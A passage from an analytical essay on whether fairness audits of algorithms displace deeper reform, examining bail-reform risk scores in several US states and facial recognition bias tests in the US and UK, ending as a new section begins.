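A nudge to save for retirement left support for the carbon tax at 44%, so people weren't simply reluctant to approve two policies at once. They seem to have hoped that the green nudge would spare them the tax, and on average they wrongly rated it at least as effective. Once they learned how little the nudge would do, support for the tax recovered, while support for the nudge barely changed (79%, compared with 82%). In the last experiment, the initial fall in support for the tax from 70% to 60% was only borderline significant, but the rise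 from 60% to 72% was clearer.

Surveys therefore do show crowding out, but being honest about what a small reform achieves can apparently prevent it. Raimi (2022) says climate campaigns should state accurately what a personal step achieves and present it as part of a larger goal. A fairness researcher could similarly report, next to the error rates, that as many people are jailed under the repaired score as before.

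LSE's *Effective carbon taxes need green nudges* disputes the premise, calling it a flaw in reasoning to treat a tax and a nudge as alternatives, since governments can use them together. Governments can, but that doesn't explain why participants who could have had both dropped the tax. A more serious weakness of the analogy is that a carbon tax costs voters money, which gives them a motive to believe in a cheap substitute, whereas closing a jail doesn't raise most people's bills. Someone who opposes closing a jail is more likely to be afraid of crime, and a fairer score might not relieve that fear at all.

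The evidence from AI policy itself is only suggestive. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for banning local data centres falls from 57% to 38% when the survey offers standards as an alternative. The offer of standards may be displacing support for a ban, or some people may have preferred standards all along and chosen the ban because the survey gave them no better way to ask for control. The finding is also not about fairness. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a seven-country experiment that citizens prefer public regulation of AI to self-regulation by companies. People are therefore likely to see a company's own fairness programme as a poor substitute for law, although Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that this preference could weaken once a whole industry has acted.

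### A direct test for algorithms

A researcher could adapt the carbon tax design to pretrial detention. All participants would read the same accurate description of a county that uses a risk score, including how many people it jails before trial. The researcher would randomly assign what else each participant reads.

| Additional text | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline |
| Independent researchers found equal error rates by race | Tests displacement by a real improvement |
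| The same finding, plus a statement that the county jails as many people as before | Tests whether honesty prevents displacement |
| The score doesn't ask about race | Tests an assurance that is true but nearly empty |
| Independent researchers found unequal error rates | Tests whether exposing bias builds support for reform |
| The court's accounts passed an audit | Checks whether any good news about the court has the same effect |

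Participants would then rate the score and the court separately, and say whether they supported keeping the score, ending prediction-based detention, both or neither. If the second group trusted the score more than the baseline group did but supported ending prediction-based detention just as much, the acceptance claim would be true of the score and the displacement claim would be false. If the fourth group was as reassured as the second, much of the acceptance would be undeserved.

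The experiment would need about 1,560 people in each group, or some 9,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a ten-point fall would take about 390 per group. The researchers should recruit former defendants and state legislators as well as the general public, and ask everyone again a month later. They could also let participants divide a small payment between a group that audits algorithms and one that campaigns to close jails, since participants give up nothing by stating an opinion.

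A survey can't show what a county would do after a fairness audit. To find out, researchers could offer free audits to counties that already use risk scores and choose at random which to audit first. Over the next few years, they would compare jail budgets, local votes and campaign spending between the counties audited early and those audited late. Few counties would volunteer, so the trial could detect only large effects, and the volunteers might be the counties that expected to pass.

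## Bail reform and whether risk scores displaced deeper change

American bail reform comes closest to a real test of the displacement claim, because different states have tried different reforms. Under cash bail, defendants who deposit the sum a judge sets go home until trial, and those who can't usually wait in jail. Kentucky added mandatory risk scores to that system. New Jersey nearly ended cash bail and introduced a score at the same time. California's legislature tried to do the same, but voters blocked it. Illinois ended cash bail and gave scores only a minor role. The states didn't choose their reforms at random, so interpreting each case requires guessing what would have happened without the score. Such guesses are much more reliable for judges, who decide thousands of similar cases, than for legislatures.

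### Kentucky's mandatory scores

Starting in June 2011, a Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions and recommended release without money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results using records of more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points at first. But judges gradually returned to their old habits, and by the start of 2016 more than half of the gain had disappeared.

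The law freed fewer people than that first figure suggests, presumably because some defendants would have paid bail anyway. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low and moderate risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, and would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendations. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and new crime before trial increased.

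Kentucky's judges could already see risk levels before 2011, so the effect of the recommendation can be separated from that of the score. Scores ran from 0 to 24, and the recommendation applied only below 14. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared how decisions changed on either side of that cutoff. The share of defendants below it who got no money bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share above it. The effect was smaller, at 6 to 8 points, for defendants right next to the cutoff.

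Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation rather than to the judge. Probation officers similarly told researchers that scores protect them from criticism. In Kentucky, this protection made officials more willing to release people, although critics of risk scores worry that it makes officials comfortable with jailing people.

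In a version of the paper covering 142,089 cases, Albright found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail more for white defendants (17.5 percentage points) than for black defendants (9.4 points). Before 2011, the two groups had received lenient bail at about the same rate. The formula explains only part of the new gap. If judges had followed every recommendation, black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because black defendants more often had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

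Most of the difference in the recommendation's effect arose between courtrooms, because judges who saw more black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Three-quarters of the difference disappears once Albright accounts for how each judge responded. A bias audit of the score would have missed this, since the disparity came from which judges followed the recommendation. This illustrates Narayanan's point that fairness is a property of a whole organisation.

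Without the 2011 law, Kentucky's judges would probably have kept setting money bail about as often as before. We can be fairly confident of this because decisions above and below the line had moved together until the recommendation was introduced. Stevenson and Albright measured these decisions and did not study reform campaigns, so their work doesn't show whether the law reduced interest in a larger reform. Even though the law lost half its effect within five years, it could have satisfied legislators who never checked its results, but nobody has shown that it did.

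### New Jersey's new system

A 2013 study of New Jersey's jails by the consultant Marie VanNostrand contributed to the state's bail reform. It found that about 12% of the people in the jails were there only because they couldn't pay bail of $2,500 or less. In 2014 voters amended the state constitution to let judges detain dangerous defendants without bail. A law that took effect in January 2017 nearly ended cash bail, set deadlines for trials and introduced the Public Safety Assessment, the risk score that Arnold Ventures had paid researchers to develop. Judges statewide set cash bail only 44 times that year.

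According to New Jersey's courts, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell from 8,899 at the end of 2015 to 4,995 at the end of 2018, a drop of 44%. Supporters of risk scores often cite this drop. But the number had already fallen to 7,173 by the end of 2016, before the law took effect, perhaps because police and courts were preparing for it. The state also introduced the score alongside several other changes, any of which could have reduced the jail population by itself. For example, a court that stops requiring money bail will release people who are in jail because they can't pay, whether or not it scores them. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) faced a similar problem in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, because it studied the same score together with the policy changes that accompanied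 it.

If New Jersey had passed the same law without a score, most of the fall would probably have happened anyway, but it is much less certain that the state would have passed the law. Legislators were giving up a familiar system, and the score offered them a replacement that sounded careful. If they needed that reassurance, the score helped bring about a larger reform rather than displacing one. An abolitionist could answer that the score tied the new system to prediction and made it harder to imagine a state with no pretrial detention. That may be so, but ending pretrial detention was hardly a realistic option in 2014.

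The number of people in jail fell by about 6,000 between 2012 and 2018. The racial make-up of the jails didn't change. Black people were 54% of those in jail in both years, so thousands fewer black people were in jail on a given day. Green's test, whether a reform reduces reliance on jail, reflects what happened to black defendants much better than the percentages alone, which would suggest that the reform achieved nothing for them.

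### Two trials of the Public Safety Assessment

Randomised trials can isolate the effect of the risk score, which New Jersey's figures can't. The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to estimate the risk of a missed court date, a new offence and a new violent offence. A second formula, which each jurisdiction sets, turns these estimates into a recommendation that the judge is free to ignore.

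*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested the score in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court official saw the score in a randomly chosen half of first hearings, and researchers then followed the defendants for two years. Showing the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people with the second-highest score for new offences, 45% were released without cash bail when the official saw the score, compared with 58% when the official didn't. But showing the score had no detectable effect on new crime (28% with it, 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

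The researchers offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the score sorted defendants poorly, because people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a summary from a group that helps courts adopt the tool, cites validation studies from four other states, but a score can work in one place and do badly in another. The second explanation is that bail itself hardly affects behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without cash bail but behave if they had to pay it. The rest would act the same either way, so the court could improve little even if it predicted their behaviour perfectly.

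The second trial covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges set bail from a paper file without seeing the defendant. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the same breakdown for interim data from Dane County. Adding up their figures gives the share of cases in which the judge required no cash bail.

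| Cases with no cash bail | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the score | 75% | 18% |
| Judge saw the score | 74% | 24% |
| If judges had always followed the recommendation | 64% | 65% |

The recommendations were about equally lenient in Dane County and Utah, but the judges' own leniency differed, so following the score exactly would have made Dane County harsher and Utah much more lenient. This supports Green's charge that adopting a score doesn't determine the outcome, and it also shows that the outcome isn't always bad. In Utah, showing judges the score spared about 5 in every 100 defendants from cash bail. Even when they saw the score, judges required cash from about seven in ten of the defendants it recommended releasing.

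Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that relying on the score alone would have led to more mistakes than the judges made in Dane County, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. This contrasts sharply with the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for New York, using a more complex algorithm and assuming that judges would follow it.

Because assignment was random, we can be quite sure that without the score, outcomes would have been nearly the same in Dane County, and Utah courts would have used somewhat more cash bail. The trials didn't measure public opinion, but they weaken the argument for accepting some displacement in return for help now. If a score doesn't reduce anyone's time in jail, it isn't worth even a small loss of support for a larger reform.

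### California's vote

In California, risk scores became part of the larger reform and may have contributed to its failure. Governor Jerry Brown signed S.B. 10, a law to replace cash bail with risk scores, in August 2018. The American Civil Liberties Union's California affiliates had sponsored the original bill but withdrew their support after late amendments gave judges broader powers to detain people. Other civil rights groups also objected to the scores.

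The bail industry, which the law would have put out of business, collected enough signatures to suspend it until a referendum in November 2020. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state Democratic Party wanted to keep the law, while Human Rights Watch and the state NAACP sided with the bail companies against it. About 56% of voters rejected the law.

The result doesn't show how many people voted against risk scores and how many voted for cash bail. A bill without scores might have kept the support of more civil rights groups, though they also objected to the detention powers. But it might have lost the judiciary's support, since a working group appointed by the state's chief justice had recommended in 2017 that risk-based decisions replace money bail. The bail companies would have fought any version. So a law without scores might have done better with voters but worse in the legislature, and we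 can't be confident that it would have passed both.

In California some of the people who most wanted to end cash bail disliked risk scores so much that they voted with the bail industry. This differs from the displacement that critics of fairness work usually describe, in which people settle for the score. After the measure's defeat, California kept both the scores and the cash bail they were supposed to replace, because the state had already begun paying for pilot programmes that used the scores in more than a dozen counties. In 2021 the state's highest court achieved part of the reform by ruling that judges may not jail people solely because they can't afford bail.

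### How reformers turned against scores

The dispute in California was part of a national shift in opinion about risk scores. In May 2017, several defence lawyers' organisations, including the National Legal Aid & Defender Association, issued a joint statement supporting pretrial risk scores. They hoped the scores would replace money bail and get their clients out of jail. In July 2018, civil rights groups rejected the scores but also set conditions for places that used them anyway, such as never letting a score recommend detention and giving defence lawyers the means to challenge it.

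The Pretrial Justice Institute had promoted risk scores for years, but in February 2020 it concluded that they could no longer be part of a fair pretrial system because the data behind them reflected structural racism. It continued to oppose money bail.

Technical findings probably contributed to this, although evidence of racial disparity had not been enough to put off the defence organisations. They endorsed scores a year after ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS and some months after the theorem on calibration and error rates, perhaps because they had seen what judges did without scores. By 2020 reformers also had Stevenson's evidence that Kentucky's judges ignored the recommendations, and a July 2019 statement in which 27 researchers argued that the technical flaws of pretrial scores couldn't be fixed. The Institute's stated reason is close to the one those researchers gave, but also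 to what the civil rights groups had been saying since 2018. Pressure from campaigners may have mattered more than the statistical evidence.

The sequence is evidence against a simple version of the displacement claim, at least for professional reformers. People who had spent years on the smaller reform moved on to a larger one, partly because of research on the smaller one. But the money and staff time that went into installing scores could have gone to campaigns for release without prediction, and no one seems to have added them up.

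### How much danger justifies a month in jail?

American constitutional law lets the state detain someone before trial when the public's interest in safety outweighs the person's interest in liberty. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson base the survey that Narayanan cites on this test. They take the test literally and conclude that detention must prevent more harm than it causes. The harm to an accused person has to count in full because that person is legally innocent.

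The median respondent thought that one day in jail was as bad as being the victim of a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers varied little by race, sex or class, or by whether respondents had been to jail or been victims of crime.

In one study of COMPAS, 2.5% of defendants in the highest risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. Going by the median respondent's answer, doing so would inflict as much harm as 40 aggravated assaults to prevent about one. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that most pretrial detention for dangerousness fails the test.

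Rearrests miss many crimes, so the real ratio must be less extreme. But even if only a fifth of violent offences led to an arrest, the court would still have to jail eight people to prevent one offence. A more serious objection is that many people don't think an arrested person's suffering should count as much as a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that this attitude explains current practice, and they admit that it is hard to dismiss when the accused has credibly threatened someone. They leave aside the risk that a defendant will flee and the burdens that crime and jail place on everyone else.

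The survey also counts against the narrowing claim, if that claim means that anyone who works with such numbers will stop asking whether to jail people at all. A form of the same question comes up in the Utah trial. Imai and colleagues show that whether judges decide better with the score depends partly on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. The more harm one thinks it does, the better the score looks, because the score made Utah's judges more lenient. The statistics can't settle how harmful cash bail is, so anyone who uses them to evaluate the score has to make that judgment.

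Imai and colleagues also object to risk scores in general, because a score estimates what a defendant will do if released but not whether bail would change it. They distinguish defendants who will stay out of trouble with or without bail, those who will offend either way, those whom bail would stop from offending, and those whom it would cause to offend. Only defendants whom bail would stop give the court a reason to demand money, but a conventional score can't separate them from those who will offend either way. Arnold Ventures paid for the Public Safety Assessment and also helped to fund this criticism of it, which is a small piece of evidence against the interest claim.

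### Illinois and reform without reliance on scores

In September 2023 Illinois became the first state to end cash bail completely. Under the Pretrial Fairness Act, prosecutors who want someone held must ask a judge, and only certain charges qualify. Courts may consult a risk score but can't detain anyone because of the score alone. Griffin (2024), who writes for the Loyola University Chicago team evaluating the law, describes its limits on detention as broad.

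Judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, were already using a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, when the county's chief judge told them in September 2017 to set bail that defendants could afford. Loyola researchers found that the share of felony defendants released before trial then rose from 77% to 81%, or about 500 more people, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Loyola study confirms that bail reforms increase equal justice*. The share of released defendants who missed court rose from 17% to 20%. The share accused of a new crime stayed at about 17%, but with 500 more people released, that rate implies about 85 more defendants facing new charges.

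The MacArthur Foundation, which promotes local reforms like this one and so has an interest in crediting them, thinks that without this reform and Loyola's analysis of it, Illinois might not have had the support to end cash bail statewide. But the order of events is hard to reconcile with the claim that risk scores displaced deeper change. Illinois's largest county adopted a score, then made a modest change to bail, and six years later the state went further than any other. If the score reduced support for larger change there, it can't have reduced it by much. One could still argue that Illinois would have acted sooner without the score, but there is no way to check.

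New York also made a large change without building it around a risk score. Its 2019 law ended money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. The Prison Policy Initiative (2023), which campaigns against mass incarceration, reports that the share of people rearrested within two years fell from 50% before the reform to 44% after it. Legislators have since narrowed the law several times, so a reform can be partly reversed even if it isn't built around a score.

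The law's effects in Illinois have been smaller than either side predicted. Hancock (2024), in *A year after end of cash bail, early research shows impact*, reported that jail populations were down a year after the law began. The Washington Examiner's *Illinois experiment eliminating cash bail hasn’t shown crime spike one year in* reports that missed court appearances fell from 17% to 15% and that reported violent and property crime fell by 12%. David Olson, who co-directs the Loyola centre, declined to credit the law for the drop in crime, which might have been larger without it.

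According to The Chicago Reporter (2026), the average population of Cook County's jail fell by just over 14% at first but has since risen above its level before the law, and racial disparities persist, particularly among people charged with possessing guns. In April 2026, Olson told McLean County officials that their county detains people at a higher rate than most others in Illinois (WGLT, 2026).

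Volunteers who watched detention hearings in Chicago found that judges jailed the accused in 74% of the cases where prosecutors asked for it. About 30% of the accused had scores low enough to suggest release with few conditions, but judges ordered jail or electronic monitoring for 80% of that group, according to INPJ (2026), a network that campaigned for the law. These percentages come from cases that prosecutors had picked out as dangerous, so they don't describe everyone arrested in Chicago. Still, judges there seem to disregard low scores much as judges in Kentucky and Utah do. Illinois would probably have about the same law and jail population without the score.

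Judges still make predictions after a state ends cash bail. An Illinois judge who detains someone as dangerous is forecasting what that person will do, as Mayson warned would happen in courts that reject risk scores. Green treats ending cash bail and ending pretrial detention as the larger reforms, but a state can end cash bail without making much progress toward ending detention.

The most direct threat to these reforms now comes from people who want cash bail back. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to list places that had largely ended cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety, and told federal agencies to identify funding they could withhold from those places. The order makes no exception for places that replaced cash bail with a risk score. The scores have given reformers in New Jersey and California little protection, if they hoped a scientific instrument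 would take bail out of politics.

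## Facial recognition after the discovery of unequal error rates

In bail reform, evidence of racial disparity came early and seems to have changed few minds by itself. Facial recognition looks like the opposite case, and both sides cite it in support. Defenders of fairness work can say that researchers measured the software's errors in 2018 and that an American city banned its agencies from using the software a year later. Critics can reply that vendors corrected much of the error, and that British police now cite a favourable test while scanning more people.

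### The two audits

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned people, so the researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three points as "darker".

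| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy, which ranged from 88% to 94%, would have missed the unequal error rates. On the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality, every mistake by Microsoft's program involved a darker-skinned woman, so bad photographs don't explain the disparity.

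Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising a face, and *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) treats the two as separate lines of research. Public debate often confused them. Better evidence about the kind of software police use came in December 2019, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, published tests of 189 algorithms from 99 vendors. ID Tech Wire reports that African American women were more likely than other groups to be falsely matched when the software searched for one face among many. In one-to-one comparisons, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. But some of the search algorithms had no detectable gap, and these were among the most accurate.

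In August 2018, Buolamwini and Raji retested the three companies' programs (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Buolamwini and Raji also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. These misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, rates similar to those of the first three companies in 2017. The contrast suggests that public embarrassment caused the improvement, but Amazon and Kairos were tested only once, so they may also have been improving.

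The vendors repaired the product, as the critics had predicted. But the auditors Buolamwini and Gebru also wrote that people should monitor how police use the software as well as its accuracy. The Algorithmic Justice League later published a proposal by Buolamwini and three colleagues for a federal office modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, the kind of plan Powles had said was missing. This is evidence against the narrowing claim, at least for the people who did the best-known work on bias in facial recognition.

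### How much the audits had to do with the bans

San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019. The ordinance justifies it mainly on the grounds that facial recognition will make racial injustice worse and threaten people's ability to live without continuous government monitoring. Its finding on the technology doesn't mention error rates. The ban was one clause in a wider law that required city departments to get approval for many kinds of surveillance equipment. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had started a national campaign for such laws in 2016, before anyone had audited these programs.

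The ACLU did cite errors when they helped its case. In May 2018, it and other groups asked Amazon to stop selling its facial recognition software to governments, mainly because officials could use it to track protesters and immigrants. Two months later, the ACLU ran photographs of every member of Congress through the software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

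The audits had more influence on Boston's ban, in June 2020. Ricardo Arroyo, one of its sponsors, objected to racial bias in the software, and also said that surveillance could discourage people from protesting. The city's police commissioner, William Gross, told councillors that he wasn't interested in the technology until it was 100% accurate, and that as a black man he could be misidentified too. Gross and Arroyo agreed for the moment, but more accurate software would remove Gross's objection without addressing Arroyo's concern about protest.

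The audits therefore seem to have contributed to the bans, more in Boston than in San Francisco. San Francisco might well have acted without them, because its campaigners had an older argument that didn't depend on accuracy.

Amazon disputed the audit of its facial recognition program in January 2019 and kept offering the program to police for another 17 months. On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and huge protests followed. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it had stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use on 10 June, which it later extended indefinitely. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law governing it.

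The protests explain the timing, since the audits alone had not changed Amazon's position. The audits probably help explain why the companies gave up this product and not the many others they sold police, because by 2020 facial recognition was the police technology best known for failing black people. The sacrifice was also fairly small. Microsoft said it wasn't selling the software to American police departments anyway, and specialist vendors stayed in the market.

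### When accuracy becomes the condition for use

In March 2020 Washington State's legislature passed the kind of law that Microsoft had been lobbying for, and the company's president praised it publicly. It lets state and local agencies use facial recognition if they meet certain conditions. Vendors must open their software to independent tests for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups, and must plan to correct any such differences the tests find. The law also requires a warrant for most continuous surveillance. The ACLU's state affiliate opposed the law and wanted a moratorium.

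This is decent evidence for the interest claim, because a company that had just shown it could reduce its errors supported a law that made errors the main obstacle to selling its product. It is weaker evidence for the displacement claim, because the law didn't stop King County, which includes Seattle, from passing a ban in 2021 on its own agencies' use of the technology.

Virginia is a more direct example of how objecting to a technology's errors can lead to its approval. In 2021 the state barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature authorised it. A year later the legislature lifted the ban for software that scored at least 98% in a NIST evaluation and performed similarly across demographic groups. A vendor could meet those conditions by improving its product. The legislature also limited what police could use the software for.

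New Orleans weakened its ban in the same year for a different reason, which had little to do with accuracy. The city council had prohibited facial recognition in December 2020, and in July 2022 it let police use the technology to investigate violent crime, which had risen sharply. Privacy objections still apply when the software becomes more accurate, but fear of crime can outweigh them.

San Francisco kept its ban, though by 2024 its police had asked neighbouring forces several times to run searches for them. These examples are too few, and the cities differ in too many other ways, to show whether bans last longer when they are justified by concerns about surveillance rather than about error.

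### What British police did with a favourable test

Britain has had no bans on police use of facial recognition, but it has the best documentation of how police respond to complaints of bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in *Bridges*, partly because the force had not made sure that its software wasn't biased by race or sex. The ruling was a success for the objection based on error. The obvious remedy was to test the software, and the Metropolitan Police in London (the Met) and South Wales Police commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute.

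*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield 2023) reports a test of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts officers when the similarity score exceeds a threshold. In the summer of 2022, about 400 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, some 4,000 times in total. The laboratory later replayed the video against 178,000 custody photographs, far more than any real watchlist contains, so that rare mistakes would show up. It also added the volunteers' own photographs to see how often the software recognised them.

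| Threshold | Walks on which the software recognised a listed volunteer | Asian volunteers with a false match | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

A low threshold catches more wanted people but produces more false matches, mostly of black people. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above, where the imbalance between groups was not statistically significant, and judged the system "equitable" at those settings.

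That judgement deserves less confidence than police have given it. At 0.60 only six people had a false match, and none was white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks. If false matches had been equally likely for everyone, the chance that none of the six would be white was about 3%. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the result. Mansfield also estimates that, with a typical London watchlist of 10,000, the false alert rate at 0.60 was about 1 in 4,300 for black men and below 1 in 10,000 for white men. Such errors are rare for everybody, which is a good reason to worry about them less, but six people with false matches are too few to show that two groups have the same error rate.

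ID Tech Wire soon dropped the caveats, reporting that at the Met's settings "bias was eliminated from the system". The police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, claims only that at some settings the differences between groups are not significant. Others welcomed the test for good reasons. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge noted that campaigners had been asking for independent testing, but added that more work was needed to make the use of these systems fair and accountable.

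The Met had paused its use of live facial recognition and said the laboratory's findings gave it the confidence to resume, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. This is some of the most direct evidence for the acceptance claim, because officials credited a test with their decision, but it concerns officials rather than the public. Their confidence was partly justified, since Mansfield found that false alerts had fallen from about 1 in 1,000 in earlier trials to 1 in 6,000, even with a larger watchlist.

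Opponents still had other objections after the test. Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, replied that the technology was "suspicionless mass surveillance" that turned people into "walking ID cards". It also complained about bias. A good result therefore weakened the group's complaint about bias but not its main argument, which was about surveillance.

### The database search that police preferred biased

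Police also search for suspects after a crime by comparing a photograph with more than 19 million custody images on the Police National Database. These searches use different software, from Cognitec, and the laboratory's findings for it were much worse.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how often searches for people who were not in a test database of 180,000 images still returned a match above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The figure was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men. At 0.9 there were no false matches for any group, but the groups still differed in how often the software found people who were in the database: 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for black people. The laboratory points out that a false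 match harms the person whose custody picture comes up in the results, not the person in the photograph used for the search.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents they obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and the council ordered a higher threshold. The change apparently removed most of the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its order the following month.

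Some of the lost matches must have been correct. On the laboratory's clear photographs, a threshold of 0.9 removed only about 8% of correct matches, but real images of suspects are often blurred or badly lit, so the police probably lost a larger share. Nobody has published how many of the missing leads were useful. The Home Office (the ministry responsible for policing) and the council refused to say which threshold they had gone back to.

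This episode doesn't fit the critics' account very well. The Met had welcomed a favourable test that let it resume using facial recognition, but when greater fairness meant finding fewer suspects, the police put finding suspects first. The episode doesn't fit the hopeful account either, because almost nothing changed for more than a year after a careful government-funded audit found serious bias.

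Secrecy made that easier, because the public learned of the findings only in December 2025, in a report that Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* describes as "tucked into an announcement" about wider use of the technology. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known either, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but the APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design". American companies acted within seven months of an audit that publicly named them, but British police faced no such pressure until journalists and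 the Home Office published the findings.

### The position in late 2026

The main legal challenge to live facial recognition in London no longer relied on racial bias. Officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, near London Bridge in February 2024 after the Met's cameras misidentified him as his brother, who was on the watchlist. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the Met's policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to put cameras and whom to look for.

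Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo lost their challenge to the police's live facial recognition policy in April 2026. According to the official summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the judges found that the policy limited officers' discretion clearly enough. The claimants had not asked them to decide whether the surveillance was proportionate. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, thinks the claimants missed an opportunity when they, in the court's phrase, "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

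Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues note that police rely on the 2023 test to meet their legal duties on equality, and that nobody in the case challenged its method or conclusions. The successful objection in 2020 had thus led to a test that protected the police in 2026. But an objection to the surveillance itself, or at least to its breadth, did no better in court, so campaigners can't assume that the longer-lasting argument will win.

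The government has since offered both kinds of safeguard. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a law limiting police use of the technology to places where they have reason to think wanted people could be present. It also promises independent bias tests and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. None of this was in force when the ministry announced it. The promised limit on where police may use cameras answers part of the objection to surveillance, so the debate over bias has not stopped the government from considering that objection.

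Use of live facial recognition is growing. The Home Office has paid to triple the number of camera vans. The Met plans fixed cameras in the West End, after a six-month trial in Croydon in which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). The Home Office has also defended using the technology to enforce immigration rules (The Dispute Index, *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object*, 2026). Eight groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to abandon a planned rollout in August (Collings, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*, 2026).

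The ministry describes its new algorithm for database searches as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". Forces can't start using it until 2027, though in 2025 officials expected it to be running in 2026. A week after the announcement, the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm then in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead, not evidence. Others searched with blurred photographs or pictures of several faces. A laboratory test of the algorithm wouldn't detect these problems with how investigators use it.

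An objection based on error no longer holds once the error is gone, so anyone who shared Commissioner Gross's view should drop it if the software becomes good enough. Haggerty was right to that extent. In practice the error can last a long time, because the people who set the threshold may prefer more leads to fewer mistakes. A ban can also outlast the argument that helped to pass it if its text gives another reason, as San Francisco's does and Virginia's conditions did not. Even if the cameras in Croydon had never made a mistake, they would have scanned about 2,700 people for every arrest. Opponents would then have to persuade the public that this is too many, which an audit of error rates can't show.

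## When testing stops a system and when it certifies one

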